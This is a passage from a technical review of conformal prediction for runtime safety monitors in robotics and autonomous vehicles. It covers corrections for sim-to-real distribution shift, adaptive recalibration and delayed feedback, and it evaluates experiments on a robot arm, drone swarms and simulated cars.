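All the guarantees so far require the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution. But engineers often calibrate under one set of conditions and run the system under another. They may calibrate in a simulator and then use the real robot, retrain the controller after calibrating its monitor, or move the machine to a place with different weather or traffic. The monitor can also shift the distribution of runs if the controller responds to its alarms.

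The monitor's output does not reveal such a shift. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this problem for a neural network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Only synthetic images have reliable labels, so engineers must calibrate on those. The network makes larger errors on real images, so the calibrated threshold is too small, but the prediction sets still look plausible. Calibrating on labelled real images would restore exchangeability, but they are not available in orbit.

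Zhao and colleagues developed a method for shifts of limited size and tested it on a simulated robot arm. The engineer assumes an upper limit ε on the distance between the old and new distributions, and the method enlarges the bound enough to cover every distribution within that limit.

### Planners and monitors that change the runs

*Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot or car that must satisfy an STL formula among pedestrians or other vehicles. The method calibrates regions around the other agents' predicted positions, then searches for control inputs that satisfy the formula wherever the agents are within those regions. The guarantee requires that the distribution of the other agents' trajectories does not depend on what the controlled robot or car does. Yu and colleagues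 argue that this assumption is justified in many applications, for example when a car drives so conservatively that it barely affects pedestrians. They suggest relaxing it with robust or adaptive conformal prediction.

But cautious driving can change how pedestrians behave. A pedestrian who waits for a fast car may step out in front of one that slows down. If the recordings show only fast cars, and one pedestrian in twenty would behave differently around a slower car, the calibrated regions could miss up to an additional 5 per cent of runs beyond what was planned, as much as the entire failure probability at δ = 0.05.

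Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They recalibrate repeatedly as the controller and the surrounding agents adapt to each other, and give conditions under which this process converges. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee coverage in the iterations before it, a limitation that *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes in earlier work on iterative calibration. At each policy update, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calibrates a safety radius q under the current policy and adds a margin M for the shift that the next policy could cause. The next policy must be safe with radius q + M.

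A monitor that can trigger an intervention keeps part of its original guarantee. Suppose it judges each run once, at a fixed step t, and the controller intervenes only if the monitor doesn't certify the run. Certified runs then continue as they would have without intervention, so at most a fraction δ of all runs are certified but violate the property, as before. The guarantee doesn't cover runs in which the controller intervenes, or a second judgement after an intervention.

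As with the F-16 monitor, a guarantee for the whole system needs calibration runs that include interventions. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) studies a controller that switches to a fallback plan when a monitor detects a perception fault. One of its corollaries assumes that the environment does not change and that the calibration runs used the same fallback scheme. During those runs, a monitor with access to the true perception error triggers the alarms.

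### A higher quantile for a bounded shift

Let D₀ be the distribution of the calibration trajectories and D the distribution of the runs in use. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between them with an *f-divergence*. It is the average, over trajectories X drawn from D₀, of a convex function f applied to the ratio of the two probability densities:

D_f(D, D₀) = E[f(p(X) / p₀(X))], with f(1) = 0.

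Setting f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D₀ assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.1 and the arm drops its box in 30 per cent of simulated runs, the real arm drops it in 20 to 40 per cent of runs.

The assumed limit ε applies to trajectories, but the conformal bound applies to scores. By the *data processing inequality*, applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot increase their f-divergence. Since a run's score is a function of its trajectory, ε also limits the divergence between the score distributions. For total variation, this means that the probability of a score of at most C differs by at most ε between D₀ and D.

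The corrected bound for total variation follows in three steps:

1. Compute C by ordinary split conformal prediction, but with failure probability δ − ε instead of δ.
2. A further run from D₀ would be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so its score would be at most C with probability at least 1 − δ + ε.
3. The actual run comes from D and is independent of the calibration runs. The shift lowers the probability by at most ε, so its score is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

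C is therefore the p-th smallest of the K calibration scores, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉. This is their quantile at level (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε).

For a general f-divergence, Zhao and colleagues use a function g(β). If a bound has coverage β under D₀, g(β) is its lowest coverage under any permitted distribution. They search numerically for the β at which g(β) = 1 − δ. For total variation, g(β) = max(0, β − ε), which gives the same quantile level as the three steps.

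The table shows the effect for δ = 0.2. The last column gives the size of the smallest calibration set that produces a finite bound, which is (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε) rounded up.

| ε | Rank of C among 2,000 scores | Scores ranked above C | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,601 | 399 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 299 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 1,801 | 199 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 1,901 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.19 | 1,981 | 19 | 99 |
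| 0.20 | no finite bound | – | – |

The correction from rank 1,601 to rank 1,801 widens the bound only a little if the largest scores are close together, but a lot if a few runs have very bad forecasts. If there is no shift, an engineer who assumed ε = 0.1 gets about 90 per cent coverage instead of the 80 per cent requested.

### Why ε must be smaller than δ

If the total variation distance is ε, a fraction ε of the new runs can do something that never occurs in the calibration runs. For example, the gripper might fail in 20 per cent of runs on the real robot and never in the simulator. The scores of those runs could be arbitrarily large, so any finite bound could fail on all of them. If the permitted failure rate δ is also 0.2, those runs use it up, and no finite set of calibration runs can guarantee that the bound holds on all the others. More simulated data therefore doesn't help once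 ε reaches δ.

This limit is especially strict for the original indirect method, which gives each of H future steps a failure probability of δ/H and so requires ε to be smaller than δ/H. With the 200 steps and δ = 0.05 of the F-16 test, ε would have to be below 0.00025. With only the 5,680 calibration runs from that test, it would have to be below about 0.00007. The versions with a single score for the whole horizon use the full δ, so ε only has to be below 0.05.

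Some other f-divergences have no such limit, but a finite ε is a stronger assumption for them. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where f(z) = z ln z, a finite bound on the score exists for any finite ε, given enough calibration runs. However, this divergence is infinite if the new system can do anything that has probability zero in the simulator, so assuming a finite ε already rules out the gripper failure.

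### An F-16 flight with more noise

Zhao and colleagues first illustrate the method on a simple artificial example. They take a single altitude recording from the F-16 simulator and create new ones by adding independent Gaussian noise at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the calibration recordings and 3.5 feet for the test recordings. The aircraft must stay at or above 60 feet through step 105, and the monitor makes its prediction at step 100.

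They estimate ε = 0.142 for the scores, which raises the rank of C from 1,601 to 1,885 with 2,000 calibration runs. They repeat the test 50 times, each with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. With the direct method, only the corrected bound reaches the target coverage of 80 per cent. Both versions of the indirect method reach it even without the correction, because their bounds are already conservative.

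The value 0.142 describes the shift in the scores rather than in the trajectories. The total variation distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.07 at a single step but about 0.74 over all 106 steps, because the noise level is much easier to identify from 106 values than from one. Since 0.74 is far above δ = 0.2, an engineer who knew only the distance between the trajectory distributions would get an infinite bound. The guarantee still holds with ε = 0.142 if that value is correct, because the proof needs only a limit on the shift in the scores.

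### The Franka arm

The main experiment uses a Franka robot arm in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. The arm must pick up a box 3 centimetres wide, present it to a human inspector, who is simulated as a fixed point, and put it down at a target. The formula requires the box to come within 0.2 metres of the target at least once and within 0.9 metres of the inspector at least once. Whenever the box is within 0.9 metres of the inspector, its speed must not exceed 0.6. NVIDIA's standard pick-and-place controller moves the arm, so the only learned component is the LSTM that forecasts the box's movement.

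In the calibration runs, the box starts at a random point in a square with sides of 20 centimetres. For the test runs, the researchers move this square by 1 centimetre along each side. They have 1,926 runs from the original square and 934 from the new one. They train the LSTM on 192 of the original runs and set δ = 0.2.

| | Direct method | Indirect methods |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 917 | 25 |
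| Prediction made at step | 400 | 11 |
| Steps predicted | 516 | 13 |
| Estimated ε | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| Rank of C among 1,500 scores, uncorrected | 1,201 | 1,201 |
| Rank of C, corrected | 1,278 | 1,315 |

The indirect methods use a shortened recording with 25 time steps, about one in 37 of the original steps, because one version has to solve many small optimization problems. Their guarantee therefore covers the speed limit only at those 25 steps.

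In 50 repetitions with 200 test runs each, both indirect methods exceeded the target coverage of 80 per cent. For the direct method, Zhao and colleagues plot the coverage with and without the correction but don't state the values. They write that the uncorrected bound is smaller and can't deal with the shift. If ε = 0.051 is correct, the improvement can't have been large, because the shift lowers coverage by at most about 5 percentage points. In a single test with 200 runs, chance alone produces a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. The 50 repetitions reduce this uncertainty less than 50 independent experiments would, because each draws 1,500 calibration runs from the same 1,734.

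The researchers also excluded every run that didn't end with the box within 0.3 metres of the target, such as those with a failed grasp. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs that finish the placing task, and the monitor can't identify those runs in advance. On real hardware, failed grasps could be among the most important violations to predict.

The choice of δ also matters. At δ = 0.05, the value used in the lane-keeping tests, the method would give no finite bound for the estimated shift of 0.051, so even moving the box by 1 centimetre would be too large a change.

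### A slightly slower drone swarm

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to groups of robots. In their simulation, drones fly past 14 obstacles under a conventional flocking algorithm. The reference speed is 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. One drone must stay above a minimum height, avoid the obstacles and reach the goal area by step 120. The monitor makes its prediction at step 50.

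Reducing the speed by less than 2 per cent shifted the scores by an estimated 0.172, close to the bound of δ = 0.2. With 500 calibration runs, correcting for a shift of up to δ raises the rank of C from 401 to 487. Over 50 repetitions, coverage with the correction was centred above 80 per cent, but the lower bounds on robustness were more conservative than without it.

The researchers also monitored communication within the swarm using a spatial extension of STL. At every step, the drone itself had to be below 50 metres or able to reach another drone below that height within a communication time of 6. The estimated shifts were 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten. With five drones, the uncorrected direct method again fell short of the target.

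They then compared three trajectory predictors for this requirement, with δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.217. The target coverage was 70 per cent, and the direct method reached 78 per cent with an LSTM, 69 with a convolutional network and 87 with a transformer. Each value comes from one experiment with 100 test runs, so 69 per cent is well within sampling error of the target. The transformer had high coverage but also the loosest bounds, and its prediction errors were the largest and most variable. Both indirect methods had 100 per cent coverage with all three predictors, although the engineer had permitted failures in 30 per cent of runs.

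### Measuring ε on the deployed system

To estimate ε for the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues took 800 runs from each of the two distributions. For the direct method and both indirect methods, they fitted a smooth density to each group's scores and computed the total variation distance between the two densities. They used the largest distance as ε. This estimate has no confidence limit. The 800 runs from the test distribution also came from the same 934 as the test runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well an estimate from one set of runs works on new ones.

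An engineer with 800 runs from the deployed system wouldn't need ε, because those runs could serve as the calibration set. At δ = 0.2, four runs are enough for a finite bound. Zhao and colleagues say that they estimated ε only to validate their algorithms, and that in practice it can be a tuning parameter, as in robust control. But the coverage guarantee holds only if the chosen ε is at least as large as the actual shift.

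Measuring ε with a confidence limit takes at least as many deployed runs as calibrating again. Suppose the deployed system shows some new behaviour in 5 per cent of runs. The chance of seeing none of it in n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 0.05 therefore needs at least 59 deployed runs. The largest score from those 59 runs is already a valid bound at δ = 0.05 with the same confidence, without any assumption about the simulator.

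### Deriving ε from a known change

The robust method is more useful if the engineer can work out ε without running the changed system, as in the robot-arm experiment. The old and new squares of starting positions overlap in a square of 19 by 19 centimetres, which is 90.25 per cent of either one. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is therefore 0.0975. If the arm behaves the same way as before from any given starting position, this is also the distance between the trajectory distributions, apart from the effect of excluding failed runs. With this ε, the rank of C would be 1,348 instead of 1,278, so the bound would be somewhat more conservative, but the engineer could compute it without running the changed system.

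When only the starting conditions change, another option is to give more weight to calibration runs whose starting conditions are more common in the new distribution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use such weights for STL formulas learned from data. They estimate the ratio between the two distributions from a limited number of deployment runs, so errors in this estimate affect the guarantee. Weighting also requires calibration runs from every region where new runs can start. In the robot-arm test, 9.75 per cent of the new starting positions lie outside the old square, so no weighting of the old runs can cover them.

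An engineer can also limit the shift that a monitor causes. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* combines an f-divergence correction with a safety override. A run with the override is identical to one without it until the override first acts, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of run is at most the share of runs in which it acts. The engineer can estimate this share by replaying the monitor on separate recorded runs. If the override would act in 3 per cent of them, allowing for it adds about 0.03 to ε. But a larger ε enlarges the prediction region, which makes the override act more often, so the engineer must repeat the calculation until ε covers the resulting share. At δ = 0.05, there may be no such ε.

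The theory also permits a different distance for each calibration point. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives more weight to calibration points close to the current state and control input. It assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually with the state and input, and derives a limit on the loss of coverage from the distances. Concentrating the weight on the closest points reduces this loss, but it also reduces the effective sample size and can make the bound on the error infinite.

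### Small changes in every run

Total variation is a poor measure when every run changes slightly. Suppose all simulated scores lie between 0.10 and 0.11 metres, and a sensor offset on the real system adds 0.02 metres to each. The two sets of scores don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and the robust method gives no finite bound, even though adding 0.02 metres to the old bound would be enough.

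*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) therefore uses two limits. Scores may move by up to d, and a fraction ε of runs may change arbitrarily. To correct the bound, the paper takes the quantile at the higher level, as with total variation, and then adds d. In the sensor example, the engineer would set d = 0.02 and ε = 0. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this approach to planning in changed environments.

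An engineer may be able to measure such small physical differences. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to bound the simulation gap in the next state, with a stated confidence, for every state and control input. This bound covers only one step, so to obtain d, the engineer must still work out how much the differences can change the score over a whole run, in which small errors may accumulate or the controller may correct them.

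## A small racing car on unfamiliar data: recalibrating during operation

The correction for the robot arm gives no finite bound once the distribution shift is as large as the failure probability δ. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied two simulated cars with learned controllers and estimated shifts between 0.142 and 0.454, all above δ = 0.1. They therefore assume no limit on the shift. Their monitor compares its predictions with what happens and adjusts its margin during the run, a method called *adaptive conformal prediction*. They also retrain the trajectory predictor on situations it forecast badly, which they call *incremental learning*.

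Another approach is to raise an alarm whenever the controller's inputs look unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues tested this on a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, changing gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the trajectories became very unlikely given the training data, but their robustness stayed high. Alarms there would have been false, so the monitor predicts robustness instead.

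### A failure level that changes with each outcome

At each step t, the monitor forecasts the next five states, computes the predicted robustness ρ̂(t), and raises an alarm if ρ̂(t) is below a margin C(t). The nonconformity score is ρ̂ − ρ, as in the direct method, but the scores come from earlier steps of the same run. C(t) is their quantile at level 1 − δ(t), where δ(t) is a working failure level that starts at δ. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule for updating it:

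δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)).

Here e(t) is 1 if the score exceeded C(t) (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the level changes.

Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits make up for one miss. With 100 stored scores, C starts as the 90th smallest. After five misses in a row, the level is 0.0775 and C is the 93rd smallest. The five new scores also enter the set, which widens the margin further.

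### Bounding the number of misses

When the level drops below 0, the rule sets C to infinity. No score can exceed C, so the next update raises the level. Since a single update lowers the level by less than γ, it never falls below −γ. Similarly, when the level rises above 1, the rule sets C to minus infinity. Every judgement is then a miss, which lowers the level, so it never exceeds 1 + γ.

After T updates with M misses, the level is δ(1) + γ(Tδ − M). Since this is at least −γ,

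M ≤ δT + (δ(1) + γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the last term is 0.105/0.005 = 21. A run of any length can therefore contain at most 21 more misses than the intended tenth.

| Updates | Intended misses | Maximum misses | Maximum miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 41 | 20.5% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 171 | 11.4% |

The upper limit on the level gives M ≥ δT − 181, which is negative for both lengths, so the miss rate could also be zero.

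The proof uses neither exchangeability nor probability, so the bound holds for every run, with any predictor and in any environment. It also avoids a problem with the lane-keeping certificates, whose error rate among certified runs could be much higher than δ. Apart from ties, every violation without an alarm is a miss of the current margin. If the monitor could check each verdict immediately, a run with 200 updates could therefore contain at most 41 such violations, even if the monitor never raised an alarm.

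A larger γ gives a tighter bound. With γ = 0.05, the extra term falls from 21 to 3, so at most 23 misses can occur in 200 updates. But three misses in a row would push the level from 0.1 to −0.035 and make the margin infinite. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 for daily stock-market data because it let the level adapt while keeping it fairly stable. In their tests, intervals with a fixed level failed for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but adaptive intervals kept close to 90 per cent coverage over two-year windows. Lin and colleagues also used 0.005 for both cars, with runs of at most 200 steps for one and 1,500 for the other.

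### What an average over time allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies to the average over a stream of data. When its assumptions hold, split conformal prediction limits the probability of a miss at one judgement chosen in advance. The adaptive rule limits only how many misses occur in a sequence, not when they occur. In the worst case, the first 23 judgements are all misses before the level falls below zero.

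Misses are likely to cluster where driving is difficult. If the monitor's margin held on every straight and failed at every corner, and corners made up a tenth of the steps, the miss rate would be exactly the intended 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues plot coverage and STL satisfaction over time, and attribute sudden drops to places that are hard to drive safely, such as sharp corners.

With a horizon of five steps, a violation such as a collision also affects only the five judgements before it. If every 200-step run ended with its first violation, the monitor could miss all five judgements each time and still stay well within the 20 misses per run that the engineer intended to allow. The rule would widen the margin only after the crash.

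An infinite margin is safe but uninformative, since the monitor raises an alarm whatever the forecast. Lin and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, notes that an engineer can keep the intervals finite by setting a minimum level, but that this may violate the bound, whose proof needs a level at which misses are impossible. Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality, because a rule that ignored the car and repeatedly gave nine infinite margins and then one of minus infinity would have a miss rate of exactly 10 per cent.

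*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies rules that allow at most δt misses in the first t judgements, for every t. At δ = 0.1, such a rule allows no misses in the first nine judgements, and only an infinite margin can guarantee this on arbitrary data. Even under this stricter rule, misses can accumulate at a dangerous corner after a long easy stretch.

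### Waiting for the formula's outcome

The formula for both cars requires a safe distance throughout the next five steps, so the monitor can compute the exact robustness only five steps after each judgement. With "always", it can sometimes detect a miss earlier, because the lowest distance so far can never rise, but it can confirm a hit only at the end. With "eventually", it can sometimes confirm a hit early but can confirm a miss only at the end.

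Lin and colleagues handle the delay with a time-lagged score from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), where Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used it to steer a drone around a flying frisbee. At step t, the monitor calculates the error of the forecast made at step t − 5 and uses it to update the level.

However, the algorithm compares this error with the current margin C(t), whereas the verdict at step t − 5 used C(t − 5). Suppose the predicted robustness at step 50 is 0.3 and the margin is 0.2, so the monitor raises no alarm. The true robustness is then −0.1, an error of 0.4. If the margin has grown to 0.5 by step 55, the algorithm records a hit, although the verdict was wrong. Dixit and colleagues state that their theorem covers only one-step-ahead forecasts. Lin and colleagues apply it by treating the robustness of the next five steps as a one-step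 prediction, but the true robustness is still known only five steps later. The limit of 41 misses therefore doesn't strictly cover the monitor's verdicts.

An engineer can fix this by storing each verdict's margin and later comparing the error with that margin. There are then two ways to update the level:

- **One shared level.** The monitor updates a single level whenever an outcome arrives. When the level drops below zero, four earlier verdicts are still waiting for their outcomes, and each could lower it further. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a delay of up to D rounds multiplies the step terms in the bound by D. With D = 5, the extra term becomes (0.1 + 5 × 0.0045)/0.005 = 24.5.
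- **Separate levels.** El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyze a rule that calculates the level for step t + 5 from the level and outcome at step t. Steps 1, 6, 11 and so on form one sequence, steps 2, 7, 12 and so on another, and each of the five sequences behaves as if there were no delay. But each can have 21 extra misses, for a total of 105.

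| | Extra misses | Maximum miss rate, 200 outcomes | Maximum miss rate, 1,500 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 21 | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| One shared level | 24.5 | 22.3% | 11.6% |
| Five separate levels | 105 | 62.5% | 17.0% |

The delay is more serious for longer formulas. For the F-16's 200-step altitude requirement, a single level would permit 200 extra misses at these settings, and the first update would come after 200 steps. The lane-keeping formulas last until the recording ends, so the monitor could adapt only between runs.

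The effect of a delay depends on how long conditions persist. A five-step delay is short compared with a sensor fault that lasts the whole run, but long compared with a ten-step corner. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained the quality of the intervals well when each error depended directly on the previous one, but less well when the errors' variance fluctuated or the process switched between regimes.

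Separate intervals for each future step would not remove the difficulty. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) proves coverage bounds under delayed feedback, but only for each forecast distance separately. An "always" formula depends on all five steps at once, which is a reason to calibrate the formula's robustness directly.

Alarms that trigger braking would create another problem. If the monitor predicts a collision and braking prevents it, the true robustness is higher than the prediction. The rule counts this as a hit and gradually narrows the margin, so successful interventions make later alarms less likely. The bound on misses still holds, because it applies to any sequence of outcomes.

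### Retraining the predictor

Adaptive calibration compensates for bad forecasts by widening the margin, which produces more false alarms. Incremental learning tries to improve the forecasts themselves:

1. During operation, save the recent states whenever the error in predicted robustness exceeds a threshold.
2. Group the saved trajectories with K-means, an algorithm that finds clusters of similar examples.
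3. Fine-tune a copy of the original predictor on each selected cluster, and add it to the set of available predictors.
4. In later operation, use the predictor whose cluster best matches the last five states.

The original predictor is worth keeping because a network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones. In one example, the retrained predictor was better at corners but worse on straights, so the monitor switched between the two predictors.

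With split conformal prediction, an engineer would have to calibrate each new predictor on fresh runs, whereas the adaptive bound allows any change of predictor. However, retraining requires data from the new conditions, so it can't help when the car first runs in them. It also takes time. The small car's predictors needed 2,000 to 4,000 passes through the saved data.

### The two cars

The first car is a simulated F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car. It drives through a square hallway 1.5 metres wide, with sides of 20 metres and four right turns. Its controller is a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, which steers using 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner (LIDAR). The controller learned by deep deterministic policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning for continuous commands. The formula requires more than 0.3 metres between the car and the walls. To create unfamiliar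 data, Lin and colleagues removed three or five of the laser measurements, or added random noise of up to 0.9 or 1.0 to all of them.

The data include 407 runs under the original conditions and 200 for each change. The original runs start from many positions and headings, but the runs under changed conditions all start from the same position and heading. Part of the measured shift may therefore come from the starting conditions.

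The second car drives on a two-lane track with other vehicles. Its controller has two layers of 256 neurons and was trained with proximal policy optimization, another reinforcement learning method. It receives a grid that shows nearby vehicles and the road surface. Training included one other vehicle, and the unfamiliar tests included up to two, three, four or five. The formula requires a distance of more than 5.4 metres from every other vehicle. The lanes are 5 metres wide, so two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes violate the formula without crashing.

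In both tests, the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The LIDAR faults affect only the controller. On a real car, the same faults might also corrupt the monitor's data.

### Coverage and a doubtful baseline

Lin and colleagues compared five monitors: the forecast with no margin, split conformal prediction, Zhao and colleagues' bounded-shift correction, adaptive conformal prediction, and adaptive conformal prediction with retraining.

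Split conformal prediction's coverage fell from 92 per cent on the small car's original data to 88 per cent with five missing measurements and 72 per cent with the strongest noise. For the second car, it fell from 83 per cent to 64 per cent with five other vehicles. Retraining the predictor raised coverage in these three cases to 91, 87 and 83 per cent, even without adaptive calibration.

Adaptive coverage stayed within the theoretical limits in every plotted case. This is weak evidence of good performance, because the limits follow from the update rule by arithmetic and are very wide for short runs. After 200 updates, they allow any coverage above 79.5 per cent, so split conformal prediction's 88 per cent would also fall within them.

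The results for the bounded-shift correction look wrong. On the small car's original data, the correction's coverage was 41 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for split conformal prediction. Both methods used the same kind of calibration set, with one sample from each of about 61 runs. Split conformal prediction takes the 56th smallest of 61 scores, while the correction, with the shift limit set at ε = 0.08, takes the largest. With the same scores, the correction therefore can't have a smaller margin or lower coverage. Lin and colleagues attribute its low coverage to shifts larger than ε, but that doesn't explain why it did worse than no correction. Their comparison is therefore not good evidence against the correction, although its guarantee does fail for shifts larger than ε.

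The estimated shift of 0.142 on the original data also calls for caution, because an estimate from so few calibration scores will usually be above zero even if nothing has changed. Total variation also counts improvements as shifts. With the strongest noise, retraining raised the estimated distance from 0.243 to 0.321, even though the forecasts became more accurate and coverage improved.

### Missed and false alarms

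The first number in each cell is the percentage of violations that the monitor missed. The second is the percentage of alarms that were false. Both are averages over ten trials.

| Monitor | Small car, original data | Five measurements missing | Noise up to 1.0 | Second car, up to five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 60 / 7 | 52 / 0 | 21 / 3 | 18 / 29 |
| Split conformal | 34 / 32 | 44 / 15 | 10 / 21 | 10 / 33 |
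| Bounded-shift correction | 50 / 28 | 55 / 13 | 37 / 13 | 23 / 29 |
| Adaptive | 10 / 44 | 44 / 8 | 4 / 39 | 3 / 46 |
| Adaptive with retraining | – | 6 / 24 | 2 / 21 | 2 / 41 |

Adaptive calibration alone missed at most 4 per cent of violations with noise and with additional vehicles, but around four in ten of its alarms were false. With five missing measurements, it missed 44 per cent of violations, no better than split conformal prediction. Because coverage is averaged over time, it can stay within its limits while the monitor misses almost half of the dangerous situations.

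In that case, retraining reduced missed violations from 44 to 6 per cent and increased the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.8 steps, out of a possible five. With noise, its main benefit was to cut false alarms from 39 to 21 per cent. For the second car, it reduced the average position error of the forecasts from 0.634 to 0.268, but 41 per cent of alarms were still false.

With missing measurements, retraining increased false alarms from 8 to 24 per cent. Lin and colleagues explain that fewer errors exceeded the threshold for saving data, so the predictor had less to learn from. Another possible cause is how they weighted the training data. They gave runs with a crash 80 per cent of the weight when retraining for missing measurements, but none when retraining for noise. A predictor trained mainly on crashes may forecast them too often, which would catch more violations but also raise more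 false alarms. The published tests don't separate the effect of this weighting from that of retraining itself.
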